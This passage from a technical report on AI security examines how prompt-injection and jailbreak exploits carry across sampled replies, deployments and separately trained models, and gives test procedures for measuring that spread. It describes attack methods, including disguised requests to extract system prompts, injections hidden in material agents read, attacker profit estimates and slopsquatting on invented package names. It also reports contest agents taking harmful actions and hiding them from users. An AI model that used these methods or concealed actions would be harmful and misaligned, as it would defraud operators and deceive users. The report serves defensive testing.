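An operator can also use sampling as a defence by having the software run the same request three times in separate sessions and act only if all three replies call for the same payment. An exploit that works 30% of the time would then succeed 2.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would fall from 97% to about 24%. The method triples the computing cost and may block legitimate payments when the replies differ. It would also do little against a very reliable exploit. One that worked 97% of the time, the rate at which the attack on KataGo won its games, would still succeed 91% of the time.

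### A test procedure

The following steps measure how much protection sampling gives against a known exploit.

1. Decide in advance what counts as success. It is best to choose something that a program can check, such as whether a payment left the account. If the test needs an AI judge, set its temperature to 0 and find out how often it misclassifies harmless replies.
2. Start a fresh session for every attempt, with the system prompt, tools, temperature and other sampling settings that the real product uses.
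3. Send each exploit unchanged, many times, and count its successes separately from those of other exploits.
4. Report the full distribution as well as the mean, including the share of exploits that never worked and the reliability of the best one. Calculate the success rate for one, ten and 100 attempts from the separate counts, not from the mean.
5. Let a tester revise the exploits after each failure, and report these results separately.
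6. If the attacker has to predict a reply, as with passwords, measure how often the most common reply occurs. If no reply repeats, examine the token probabilities where the provider makes them available.

The number of attempts needed in step 3 depends on the lowest success rate that would still matter. If that rate is p, a tester needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

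| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Expected successes if sent once to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

Larsen recommends far fewer attempts, with one at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those numbers are for finding out what a model usually does. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. But an attacker can profit from what the model does only occasionally. If an exploit has a 10% chance of success, three attempts would miss it 73% of the time.

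Measuring how often an exploit works takes more attempts than showing that it can work. If an exploit works 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 attempts has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and an estimate from ten attempts has a margin of about 28. An exploit that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 3%, which would mean about 300 successes among 10,000 copies.

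## How to test whether different prompts and settings protect the copies

An exploit that works in one deployment (one operator's set-up of a model) may fail in another with the same weights because the system prompt, tools or limits differ. It may also trigger the flaw in both deployments but do damage in only one.

### What differs between deployments

| What differs | How it can make an exploit fail | How it can prevent harm if the exploit works |
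|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It tells the model to ignore instructions in documents | It contains no secrets to reveal |
| Conversation history | Earlier text makes the model less likely to comply | It contains nothing private |
| Tools | Their descriptions change how the model reads a request | The tool that the attacker needs is missing |
| Filters | They remove a hidden instruction before the model reads it | They block the action that the model requests |
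| Permissions | Usually they have no effect on the model | The bank refuses payments above a limit |

The system prompt, conversation history and tool descriptions can change the probability that an exploit works. Filters and permissions act outside the model, so they can stop the damage but don't remove the flaw from the weights. An operator who loosens them is exposed again.

Tests of Anthropic's agents show how much these settings can matter. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Some safeguards help much less. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

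The kind of work an agent does also affects how easily it can be attacked. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, that rate had reached 78.6%. The attacker could revise the attacks, so these results do not compare one fixed exploit in two settings.

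The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on a newer model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds its own agent on the same weights may have to supply its own safeguards. A filter that one provider runs for all its customers is as uniform as the weights, so an attacker who gets past it once may get past it everywhere.

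Ordinary differences between deployments can offer very little protection. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) tested customised versions of ChatGPT with different prompts and tools. Instructions hidden in outside material made them misuse their tools in about 92% of tests.

### One template in many deployments

A contest in March and April 2025 provides better evidence of how widely a single exploit can work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its 44 scenarios, each with its own system prompt, tools and forbidden behaviour. In one, participants had to get a medical clerk's assistant to reveal other patients' records, and in another they had to get a calendar assistant to delete all of a user's appointments. The contest ran the scenarios on 22 models and offered $171,800 in prizes, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute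 and several AI companies.

Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session averaged 12.7%. It was 5.7% when participants typed the attack into the chat and 27.1% when they hid it in material that the agent read. Participants eventually elicited every forbidden behaviour, and every model produced at least one.

These totals do not show whether the same exploit worked in different deployments, because participants could write a new one for each scenario. The researchers therefore looked for successful attacks with nearly the same wording. A language model converted each attack into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two attacks with vectors a and b is

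similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 if the vectors point in exactly the same direction. For each attack, the researchers searched the 100 most similar ones and linked any that scored above 0.9 and targeted a different behaviour. Attacks connected by a chain of links formed a group.

Most attacks were specific to one behaviour and one model, but some groups of attacks covered many behaviours and models. In one template, the attacker only had to replace the harmful request. It worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. So on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the differences between scenarios stopped this template for only 42% of the behaviours.

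That much protection would not deter the attacker in the earlier worked example. If 42% of the 100,000 copies had set-ups that blocked the exploit, the average success rate would fall from 30% to 17.4% and the break-even point would rise from 17,200 copies to about 30,500. The attacker would still make $114,000. However, the researchers chose this template because it worked on so many deployments, and a typical exploit would work on fewer.

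When many participants copy one another's attacks, an exploit can seem to work more widely than it does. Suppose a template works 5% of the time in every scenario. One attempt in each of the 44 scenarios would succeed in about two of them, but 50 attempts in each would produce at least one success in about 41. A popular template could therefore seem to work almost everywhere. The prizes depended partly on the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked.

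*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar problem in a later contest, where participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on others. One template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios, but a single participant had submitted all 63 successful versions, so they are evidence of one discovery that reached many deployments rather than 63 separate discoveries. To measure reach fairly, a tester should send the same template to every deployment the same number of times.

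### Making the prompts differ on purpose

Operators often put markers around a user's text so the model can distinguish it from their own instructions. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them to make part of the user's text look like an operator's instruction. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposed polymorphic prompt assembly, which picks the markers at random for each request, much as memory randomisation hides a program's layout.

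The researchers built a pool of 84 pairs of markers by testing candidates against strong attacks, keeping the best and having a language model produce variations on those. They then sent each of 1,200 attacks five times to an agent that summarised text. The defence stopped 98.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 98.1% on GPT-4, but 95.7% on DeepSeek-V3 and 91.8% on Llama 3.3 70B, so the claim of "over 98%" holds only for the first two. The test used known attacks and variants of them, so an attacker who revised each attempt after seeing the reply might do better.

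If the attacker knows a pool of n pairs and guesses one, the researchers calculate the chance of success as

P = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n] × q

where q is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With n = 84 and q = 5%, roughly the average for the markers in the pool, P is about 6.1%. An attacker who sent one such attack to 10,000 copies would guess correctly on about 119 of them and succeed on another 494 despite guessing wrong. Enlarging the pool would protect only the 119.

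The pool is also weak because its contents are public and a marker that leaks in a reply may be used again. Choosing among 84 markers gives only about 6.4 bits of randomness, compared with 16 in the version of Linux that Shacham and colleagues broke into. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) therefore generates new markers for every request from the time, a session number and a random value. Each marker contains 96 bits that an outsider cannot predict, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing one, and a leaked marker doesn't help with the next request.

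In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the new markers cut the success rate of one disguised request from 88% to 38%, with 100 attempts for each version. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same request succeeded 45% of the time with the old markers and 38% with the new ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Unpredictability may not explain the improvement on Llama. The attack used a fixed disguised request, and no markers leaked in any of those attempts, so it did not depend on knowing the markers. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues had found that long markers made of ordinary keyboard characters, with explicit labels, worked best. All the new markers fit this description, but the old pool varied. A fairer test would compare the new markers with a fixed marker of the same length and style.

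### Attacks that do not depend on the markers

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) argue in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* that random markers do not stop an attack that works through its meaning. They studied requests to reveal a confidential system prompt and found that models that refused a direct request often complied when it looked like a formatting task. They reason that changing the markers does not help because the model can still read the confidential text and treats the request as legitimate. They did not test this on polymorphic prompts, but Dorzhiev and Liu's results support it. When Dorzhiev and Liu asked the model to repeat its markers, it did so every time, whether the markers came from the pool or were new.

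| Defence | What an attacker must know to imitate the markers | Value of one leaked marker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed markers | The markers | It works on every later request |
| Random choice from a public pool of 84 | Which pair the request uses, a one-in-84 guess | It works whenever that pair comes up again |
| New markers for each request | 96 unpredictable bits | None after that request |

An attacker whose request works through its meaning needs none of this knowledge.

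Sahu and colleagues also directly tested whether different system prompts protect copies of one model. They sent the same requests to models with 46 different system prompts, all of which had withstood direct questions. They then had another model rewrite the prompts to include explicit rules against disclosure, and repeated the requests. The table gives the results for one of the most effective requests.

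| Model | Original prompts that leaked, out of 46 | Rewritten prompts that leaked, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 | 2 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, the differences between the original prompts protected only two of the 46. Better wording protected more, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it protected nearly all of them. Careless wording can have just as large an effect. When Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues explained the markers to GPT-3.5 in five different ways, using the same pool each time, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95%. An operator may therefore gain more by copying a well-tested prompt than by writing a different one, even though copying makes deployments more alike.

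### Why independent owners end up with similar set-ups

Many people who run models on their own machines choose the same models, formats and tools, even though thousands of combinations are available. SentinelLABS and Censys surveyed 175,108 exposed hosts running Ollama, a program for using open models (reported in The Hacker News, 2026). Of these hosts, 40,694 had both Llama and Qwen2 models installed. The same compression format was the most common in universities, large cloud companies, small hosting firms and home networks, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all formats in use. SentinelLABS attributes this to hardware, since a model has to fit into an ordinary computer's memory.

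By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so someone had changed that setting on every host in the survey. But the hosts tended to use the same models and formats, and some also used ready-made system prompts. The researchers found at least 201 hosts with standard templates that removed a model's safety instructions, though they could see only the prompts that hosts revealed.

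An attacker who reproduces the most common set-up on one machine can therefore prepare an exploit for many others. The survey did not test whether any exploit works on them, and an attacker can reach only some of the hosts at any one time. More than a third of the hosts appeared in only one observation, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

### Fooling the model and causing harm

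Many attacks fool a model without achieving what the attacker wants. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed about 460,000 attacks from a challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

| Outcome | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.8% |
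| The defences detected the email | 49.7% |
| The email passed the defences, but the assistant called no tool | 46.8% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong content or address | 1.0% |
| The attack succeeded completely | 0.7% |

The published counts imply that the assistant called the tool in about 10% of all cases, mostly in response to emails that the defences had detected. Attackers therefore fooled the model about 14 times as often as they achieved all their goals. An operator running the same model without those defences could suffer much more harm.

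The attacker's aim also affects the gap. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers who could revise their injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 41% of tasks when they only wanted to change its answer, but in 8% when they wanted it to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. A false answer may still do harm if the user acts on it.

Published success rates can also leave out harmful actions. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts but also hid it in only 8.5%. Hiding an action matters if the user could have reversed it in time, but for an irrecoverable payment the 16% is the relevant figure.

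In the 2025 contest, a participant got a pharmacy agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price by persuading it that the price was legitimate. The researchers classed this as a false success because the rules required the agent to break the law knowingly, although the buyer would have paid the same price whether or not the agent knew.

### A test procedure

The following procedure starts from an exploit that works in one deployment and measures how far it threatens others.

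1. Rebuild that deployment with dummy accounts and data, so that the exploit can do its full damage safely. Send the exploit many times to measure its reliability.
2. Change one element, such as the system prompt, and leave everything else as it was. Repeat the attempts, restore the original and change the next element. Include the conversation history, tools, filters and permissions.
3. Move the exploit to every place where an outsider could put text.
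4. Record two results for each attempt: whether the model tried to do what the attacker wanted, and whether the money, file or message actually moved.
5. Wherever the exploit fails, let a tester revise it, as in the test of random sampling.
6. Run the original exploit on a random sample of real set-ups, rebuilt in the same safe way. Give set-ups with more copies a greater chance of selection.

For step 2, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) offers an example to follow. It uses the same 20 scenarios throughout. To measure the effect of position, it changes only which tool's output contains the hidden instruction.

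Step 3 matters because a defence may work against attacks in only one location. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested the same attack text in a tool's output and in the tool's description. Defences that marked off suspicious text or repeated the user's request left agents substantially vulnerable to attacks in the description, while a filter that inspected the tools first suppressed attacks in both places.

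The harm rate from step 4 is the s in the earlier formula for an attacker's profit. The other result from step 4, how often the model is fooled, shows whether the flaw is still there for an operator with weaker limits.

| Model fooled | Harm follows | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | The changed element gives little protection |
| Often | Rarely | Protection depends on limits outside the model |
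| Rarely | Rarely | The set-up blocks this exploit, though perhaps not a revised one |

Comparing two settings takes more attempts than finding out whether an exploit works at all. If a new system prompt reduces the exploit's true success rate from 30% to 20%, a tester needs about 290 attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 attempts each, the tester would probably miss it.

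Changing one element at a time can also make a useful protection look unnecessary. Suppose a payment agent has both a spending limit and a human who approves transfers, and either is enough to stop a theft. Removing just one of them causes no losses, so the tester might conclude that neither is needed. The tester should also remove both, then restore them one at a time.

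## How to test whether an attack carries over to other models

The tests so far kept the weights fixed and varied the sampling or the set-up. An attack may also transfer, meaning that it works on a model with different weights. If transfer is common, a company may remain exposed even if it switches supplier after an attack or divides its work among several models.

### Why separately trained models share flaws

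Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trace the discovery of transfer to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a program misclassify them. An image that fooled one program often fooled others. Later researchers found the same effect in much larger image classifiers and, by 2023, in language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

Developers train language models on much of the same text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). Models also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of data and chance separately in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small models, three trained on each of 25 datasets. They gave each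 model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Then they sent each model about 3,200 jailbreaks, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

| What two models have in common | Correlation of their weaknesses | Reliable attacks on one that are also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same main training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
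| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

An attack counted as reliable if it worked at least 90% of the time. Even nearly identical models shared only 75% of their reliable attacks, because an attack that worked 17 times out of 20 (85%) on the second model didn't count as reliable there.

Chang and colleagues stress how much a new training run changes. When a model was trained again on the same data, the best of 91 attack templates remained the best in only 27% of cases. An attacker would care more that nearly 60% of reliable attacks stayed reliable on a model with different training data, as the last row of the table shows. The most effective tenth of the jailbreaks broke such a model 92% as often as the original. All 150 models had the same architecture and safety training, so models from rival companies may have less in common. The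 tested models were also small, with about a billion weights each.

Attacks may also transfer partly because models represent text in similar ways internally. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, it found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, then measured how closely these lists matched between models. Attacks transferred well between all pairs of very similar models, but also between some pairs that were not similar.

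Internal similarity predicts attack transfer less reliably between model families than within them. In *AnchorRep* (2026), Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and found a rank correlation with transfer of 0.91 within families but −0.34 between them. A tester can therefore treat high similarity within a family as a warning, but can't conclude that an attack won't transfer to another family because the similarity is low.

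Wertheizer and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce transfer. They trained five models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. After this training, at most 1.1% of 2,000 transferred attacks worked on any of the five, whereas 36% had worked on Mistral 7B before it. The defence was weaker against attacks designed for the altered models. One method succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50%.

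Biases, like jailbreaks, can transfer between models. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that small cues chosen to sway one model's answers usually swayed other models in the same direction, especially those in the same family.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that provides the most direct evidence on whether attacks transfer between commercial models. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking AI agents with prompt injections. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or home controls; in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface. Of the 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

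Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. In the other 37, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario, but Opus 4.5 in 13. A model's score on a difficult science test predicted its resistance poorly, and the company that trained it mattered more.

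To test transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. Models that could not process images received only the 2,449 attacks that did not require images.

| Target model | Share of the collected attacks that worked |
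|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the collection had already beaten at least one model. They also include attacks that had already beaten the model being tested. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks that had beaten it before. Attacks found on other models therefore worked on Opus 4.5 less than 2% of the time.

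Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, well above the roughly 30% reliability that Hughes and colleagues measured for jailbreaks on older models. A transfer rate should be compared with the attacks' success rate when rerun on their original model, not with 100%. If a set of attacks works again 55% of the time on its original model and 50% of the time on another, changing the model lowers the success rate by only 5 percentage points.

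### Attacks on strong models transfer best

The averages conceal a large difference between attacks that beat strong models and attacks that beat weak ones.

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
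| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can only get past strong safety training by exploiting something fundamental about how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks work on weak models. Other explanations also fit the data. The 13 scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed may simply have been the easiest, in which case attacks from them would work well on every model. Some participants may also have developed an attack on a weaker model before trying it on Opus 4.5. Comparing attacks from strong and weak models within the same scenario would control for scenario difficulty. With only 44 attacks, the transfer rates from Opus 4.5 have margins of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points.

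Other experiments found the same pattern with different kinds of attack, so easy scenarios are probably not the whole explanation. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), templates found on a model with 70 billion weights worked on one with 8 billion 92% of the time within four tries, but transferred much less well to one with 120 billion. *SEAL* (2026) reports that attacks developed on Qwen models transferred well to Llama models, which were more easily fooled, and that attacks developed on Llama models transferred less well to Qwen models.

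In the earlier worked example, 100,000 copies were split among ten models, and an attack found on one model was profitable if it kept more than about 11% of its success rate on the others. The attacks on Opus 4.5 would have kept at least 44% of their success rate on every other model, even if all of them had worked again on Opus 4.5 itself. With the example's other values, the attacker would make about $89,000, so using ten separate models would not deter the attack.

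But such attacks are harder to find. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the example, the attack loses money if finding it costs more than about $139,000, which is less than three times the assumed $50,000. If an exploit for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, cost $50,000 and costs rose in proportion to the number of attempts, an exploit for Opus 4.5, the strongest, would cost about $850,000. An attacker might then do better with a cheaper exploit that works only on the weaker models.

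A low average transfer rate may also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works. About 1% of the 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL, or about three, worked on Sonnet 4.5. Someone with access to both models could try all 276 on Sonnet 4.5 and keep those three. None worked on Opus 4.5, which is stronger evidence of protection, but with 276 attacks the true transfer rate could still be as high as 1%.

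### Templates and the limits of the competition

The organisers also found five groups of successful attacks that used nearly the same wording in at least three scenarios. The largest group is the template mentioned earlier, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The other four covered three to eight scenarios and five to nine models. Three of these also came from one participant each, but nine people contributed to the fourth. Similar wording does not prove that anyone copied, because people who know the same tricks can arrive at it independently.

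The organisers also used the results to decide what to publish. They released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models, and gave the full set only to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Each AI company received the attacks on its own models.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as the risk in real deployments. The test made attacks easier than they would normally be, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker would often have to discover. The organisers also switched off the filters that some providers add. But each attack had only one chance to influence the agent, while a real attacker might be able to build up to a request over several messages.

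The large numbers also make the results look more precise than they are. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results partly reflect the habits of a few people. Adapting attacks from one model to another may have made transfer look more common than it is. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, so they could not distinguish an attack that always works from one that happened to work that time.

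### What retraining did for a malware detector

If separately trained models share fewer flaws than copies do, a company could try to protect itself by training a private version of a public model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested this on part of Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Gmail scans attachments for malicious software. Running every scanner on every file would be slow, so a small neural network called Magika identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner.

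Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so an attacker could search for a flaw on their own copy. By changing five bytes, the researchers got Magika to misclassify 90% of their 1,130 test files. When they also required the files to remain usable, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious file through Gmail to their own account, although they also had to get past some of Gmail's other checks.

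They then trained the same design again on similar data with new random numbers. Attacks developed on one version worked on another only 35% of the time, even with ten bytes changed. But an attacker can also retrain the model. When the researchers trained several versions and looked for changes that fooled all of them, their success rate on an unseen version rose towards that of a direct attack. Even one extra version helped considerably. A change that fools many versions probably exploits something they have in common, rather than an accident of one version's training.

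Giving the private version a different architecture from the public one, or having it read different parts of a file, also reduced transfer from a single substitute model. Attackers with more substitutes recovered much of their lost success, and their success rate rose above 90% against the version that read different parts of a file. Training the private version to resist altered files helped against small changes but lowered its accuracy on ordinary files. That accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the model was trained to resist changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% for changes of 15 bytes.

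The defence Google adopted scrambles each file with a secret key before the network reads it. The researchers trained 512 substitute models with other keys, and attacks prepared on them transferred poorly. They report that even an attacker with large resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Like memory randomisation, the method relies on a secret that the attacker can't easily guess, and it fails if the attacker obtains the key and the private weights.

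Language models differ from Magika in ways that help both attackers and developers. An attacker would need a lot of computing to retrain a large one. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each training run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on A100 chips. But an attacker can use several existing open-weight models as substitutes. Developers may find scrambling harder to use, because Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would work as well on tasks with subtler patterns than file types.

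### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Transfer rates compare two models at a time, so they don't show how many different exploits an attacker would need to reach most of a market. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness. It is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A model counts as broken if any one of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks reaches the chosen share, the value is 1.

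Suppose a tester has three attacks and five models.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | broken | broken |
| 3 | safe | broken | broken | broken | safe |

Attack 1 alone breaks three of the five models, so the value for a 60% target is 1/5, or 0.2. Breaking all five requires attacks 1 and 2, so the value for a 100% target is 2/5, or 0.4.

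Nobody has a complete list of possible attacks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the number needed step by step. They search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This can overestimate the number. In the example, attack 3 breaks as many models as attack 1, so the search could choose attack 3 first. It would then still need attack 1 for model A and attack 2 for model E, and the estimate would be 0.6 instead of 0.4.

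A mathematical guarantee limits this error. If k* is the true minimum, τ is the number of models to break, and each search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction α of the remaining models that the best possible attack would break, the estimate is at most

k* × (1 + ln(τ) / α)

With eight models and perfect searches (α = 1), the estimate could be up to about three times the true number. The real α is unknown, and a poor search lowers it, so the method tends to make a pool look more varied than it is. A low estimate is good evidence of shared flaws, but a high one may be due only to a weak search.

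In a small experiment with programs that recognise handwritten digits, the measure reflected variety as expected. The attacker needed fewer separate attacks against programs that differed only in their random starting weights than against programs with different architectures and training methods. The difference was clearest when the attacker could make only very small changes to the images.

### What distillation does to a pool

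Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used the measure to test whether training language models on the same teacher model makes them share more flaws. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama, and a more varied pool had eight models from five developers. They trained both pools on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6, and at each stage counted the attacks needed to get the models to answer harmful requests. The table gives averages over 100 requests.

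| Pool and target | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all broken | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half broken | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, all broken | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half broken | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number of attacks needed fell at every stage, but the largest drops came at different stages in the two pools. By the end, one attack was nearly always enough to break half of the six-model pool. Breaking every model in the eight-model pool still took almost four attacks, so that pool had kept some of its original variety.

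Distillation could lower these numbers without making the models' flaws more alike. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, and a pool of weaker models needs fewer attacks even if their weaknesses are unrelated. In a third pool, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that weaker refusals are not the whole explanation, but the two percentages measure different things. A better control would train each model on a different teacher and check whether the number of attacks needed falls less.

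With six or eight models, one unusual model can change the average a lot. The researchers always used each model's most probable reply, so they did not measure attacks that work only some of the time. An attack method that happened to suit the distilled models better would exaggerate the fall, though the researchers report the same trend with other methods.

Separate experiments support the idea that distillation makes models' weaknesses more alike. Angell and colleagues trained three student models on teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless requests, along with the students' own refusals of harmful ones. For one pair, the similarity score between student and teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and for all three pairs, jailbreaks that broke the student became more effective on the teacher. Because the students never saw the teacher's response to a harmful request, an attacker could build a better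 substitute for a closed model without sending that model anything suspicious. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher with weakened safety training can also pass that weakness to its student through training data that looks harmless.

### A test procedure

Testing every attack on every model takes many runs. The competition's transfer test took about 39,000, even with only one run of each attack per model. A tester with many models can first identify those that most need testing. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the replies of 82 models from 24 providers. A full evaluation used 2,622 prompts. By combining a new model's replies to about 50 prompts with full results for similar models, they could identify the most vulnerable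 quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. The method predicts how easily a model can be jailbroken in general, but not whether a particular exploit will transfer to it.

The following steps test transfer within a chosen pool.

1. Collect successful attacks on every model, taking the same number from each model and scenario where possible. Record who or what produced each attack, and treat slight variations on one template as a single discovery.
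2. Run each attack several times on its original model to measure its reliability.
3. Send it unchanged, the same number of times, to every other model, with the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings.
4. Report the results for each pair of models, in both directions. If you also give an average, leave out the runs on the original model.
5. Let a tester revise the attacks that fail. Also have the tester develop attacks against several models at once and try them on one that played no part in the development. Report both results separately from those for unchanged attacks.
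6. Estimate systemic adversarial robustness for the share of the pool that matters, using more than one attack method. If the models sample their replies, decide in advance how often an attack must work for a model to count as broken.
7. Repeat the test when a developer releases new weights, especially if two suppliers may have trained on the same teacher.

Step 5 is necessary because an unchanged exploit can fail on a model that has the same weakness, as happened with the Go programs.

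| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often do attacks break this model? |
| Reliability | Will an exploit that worked once work again on the same model? |
| Transfer rate between two models | Will an exploit found on one model work on the other? |
| Transfer rate divided by reliability | How much of its success does an exploit lose on a different model? |
| Success of attacks developed on several models | Can an attacker prepare an exploit for a model they have not tested? |
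| Systemic adversarial robustness | How many different exploits does it take to break a given share of the pool? |

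## A worked case: software packages that models invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend a software package that does not exist. Programmers download ready-made packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, by typing a command with the package's name. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can therefore ask a model many coding questions, note the package names it invents, upload malicious code under one of those names and wait for people to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026).

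The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or send anything to the victim's copy of the model. As with the passwords that models make up, the attack works if the victim's copy writes the same thing the attacker's copy wrote.

### Repeating the same prompt

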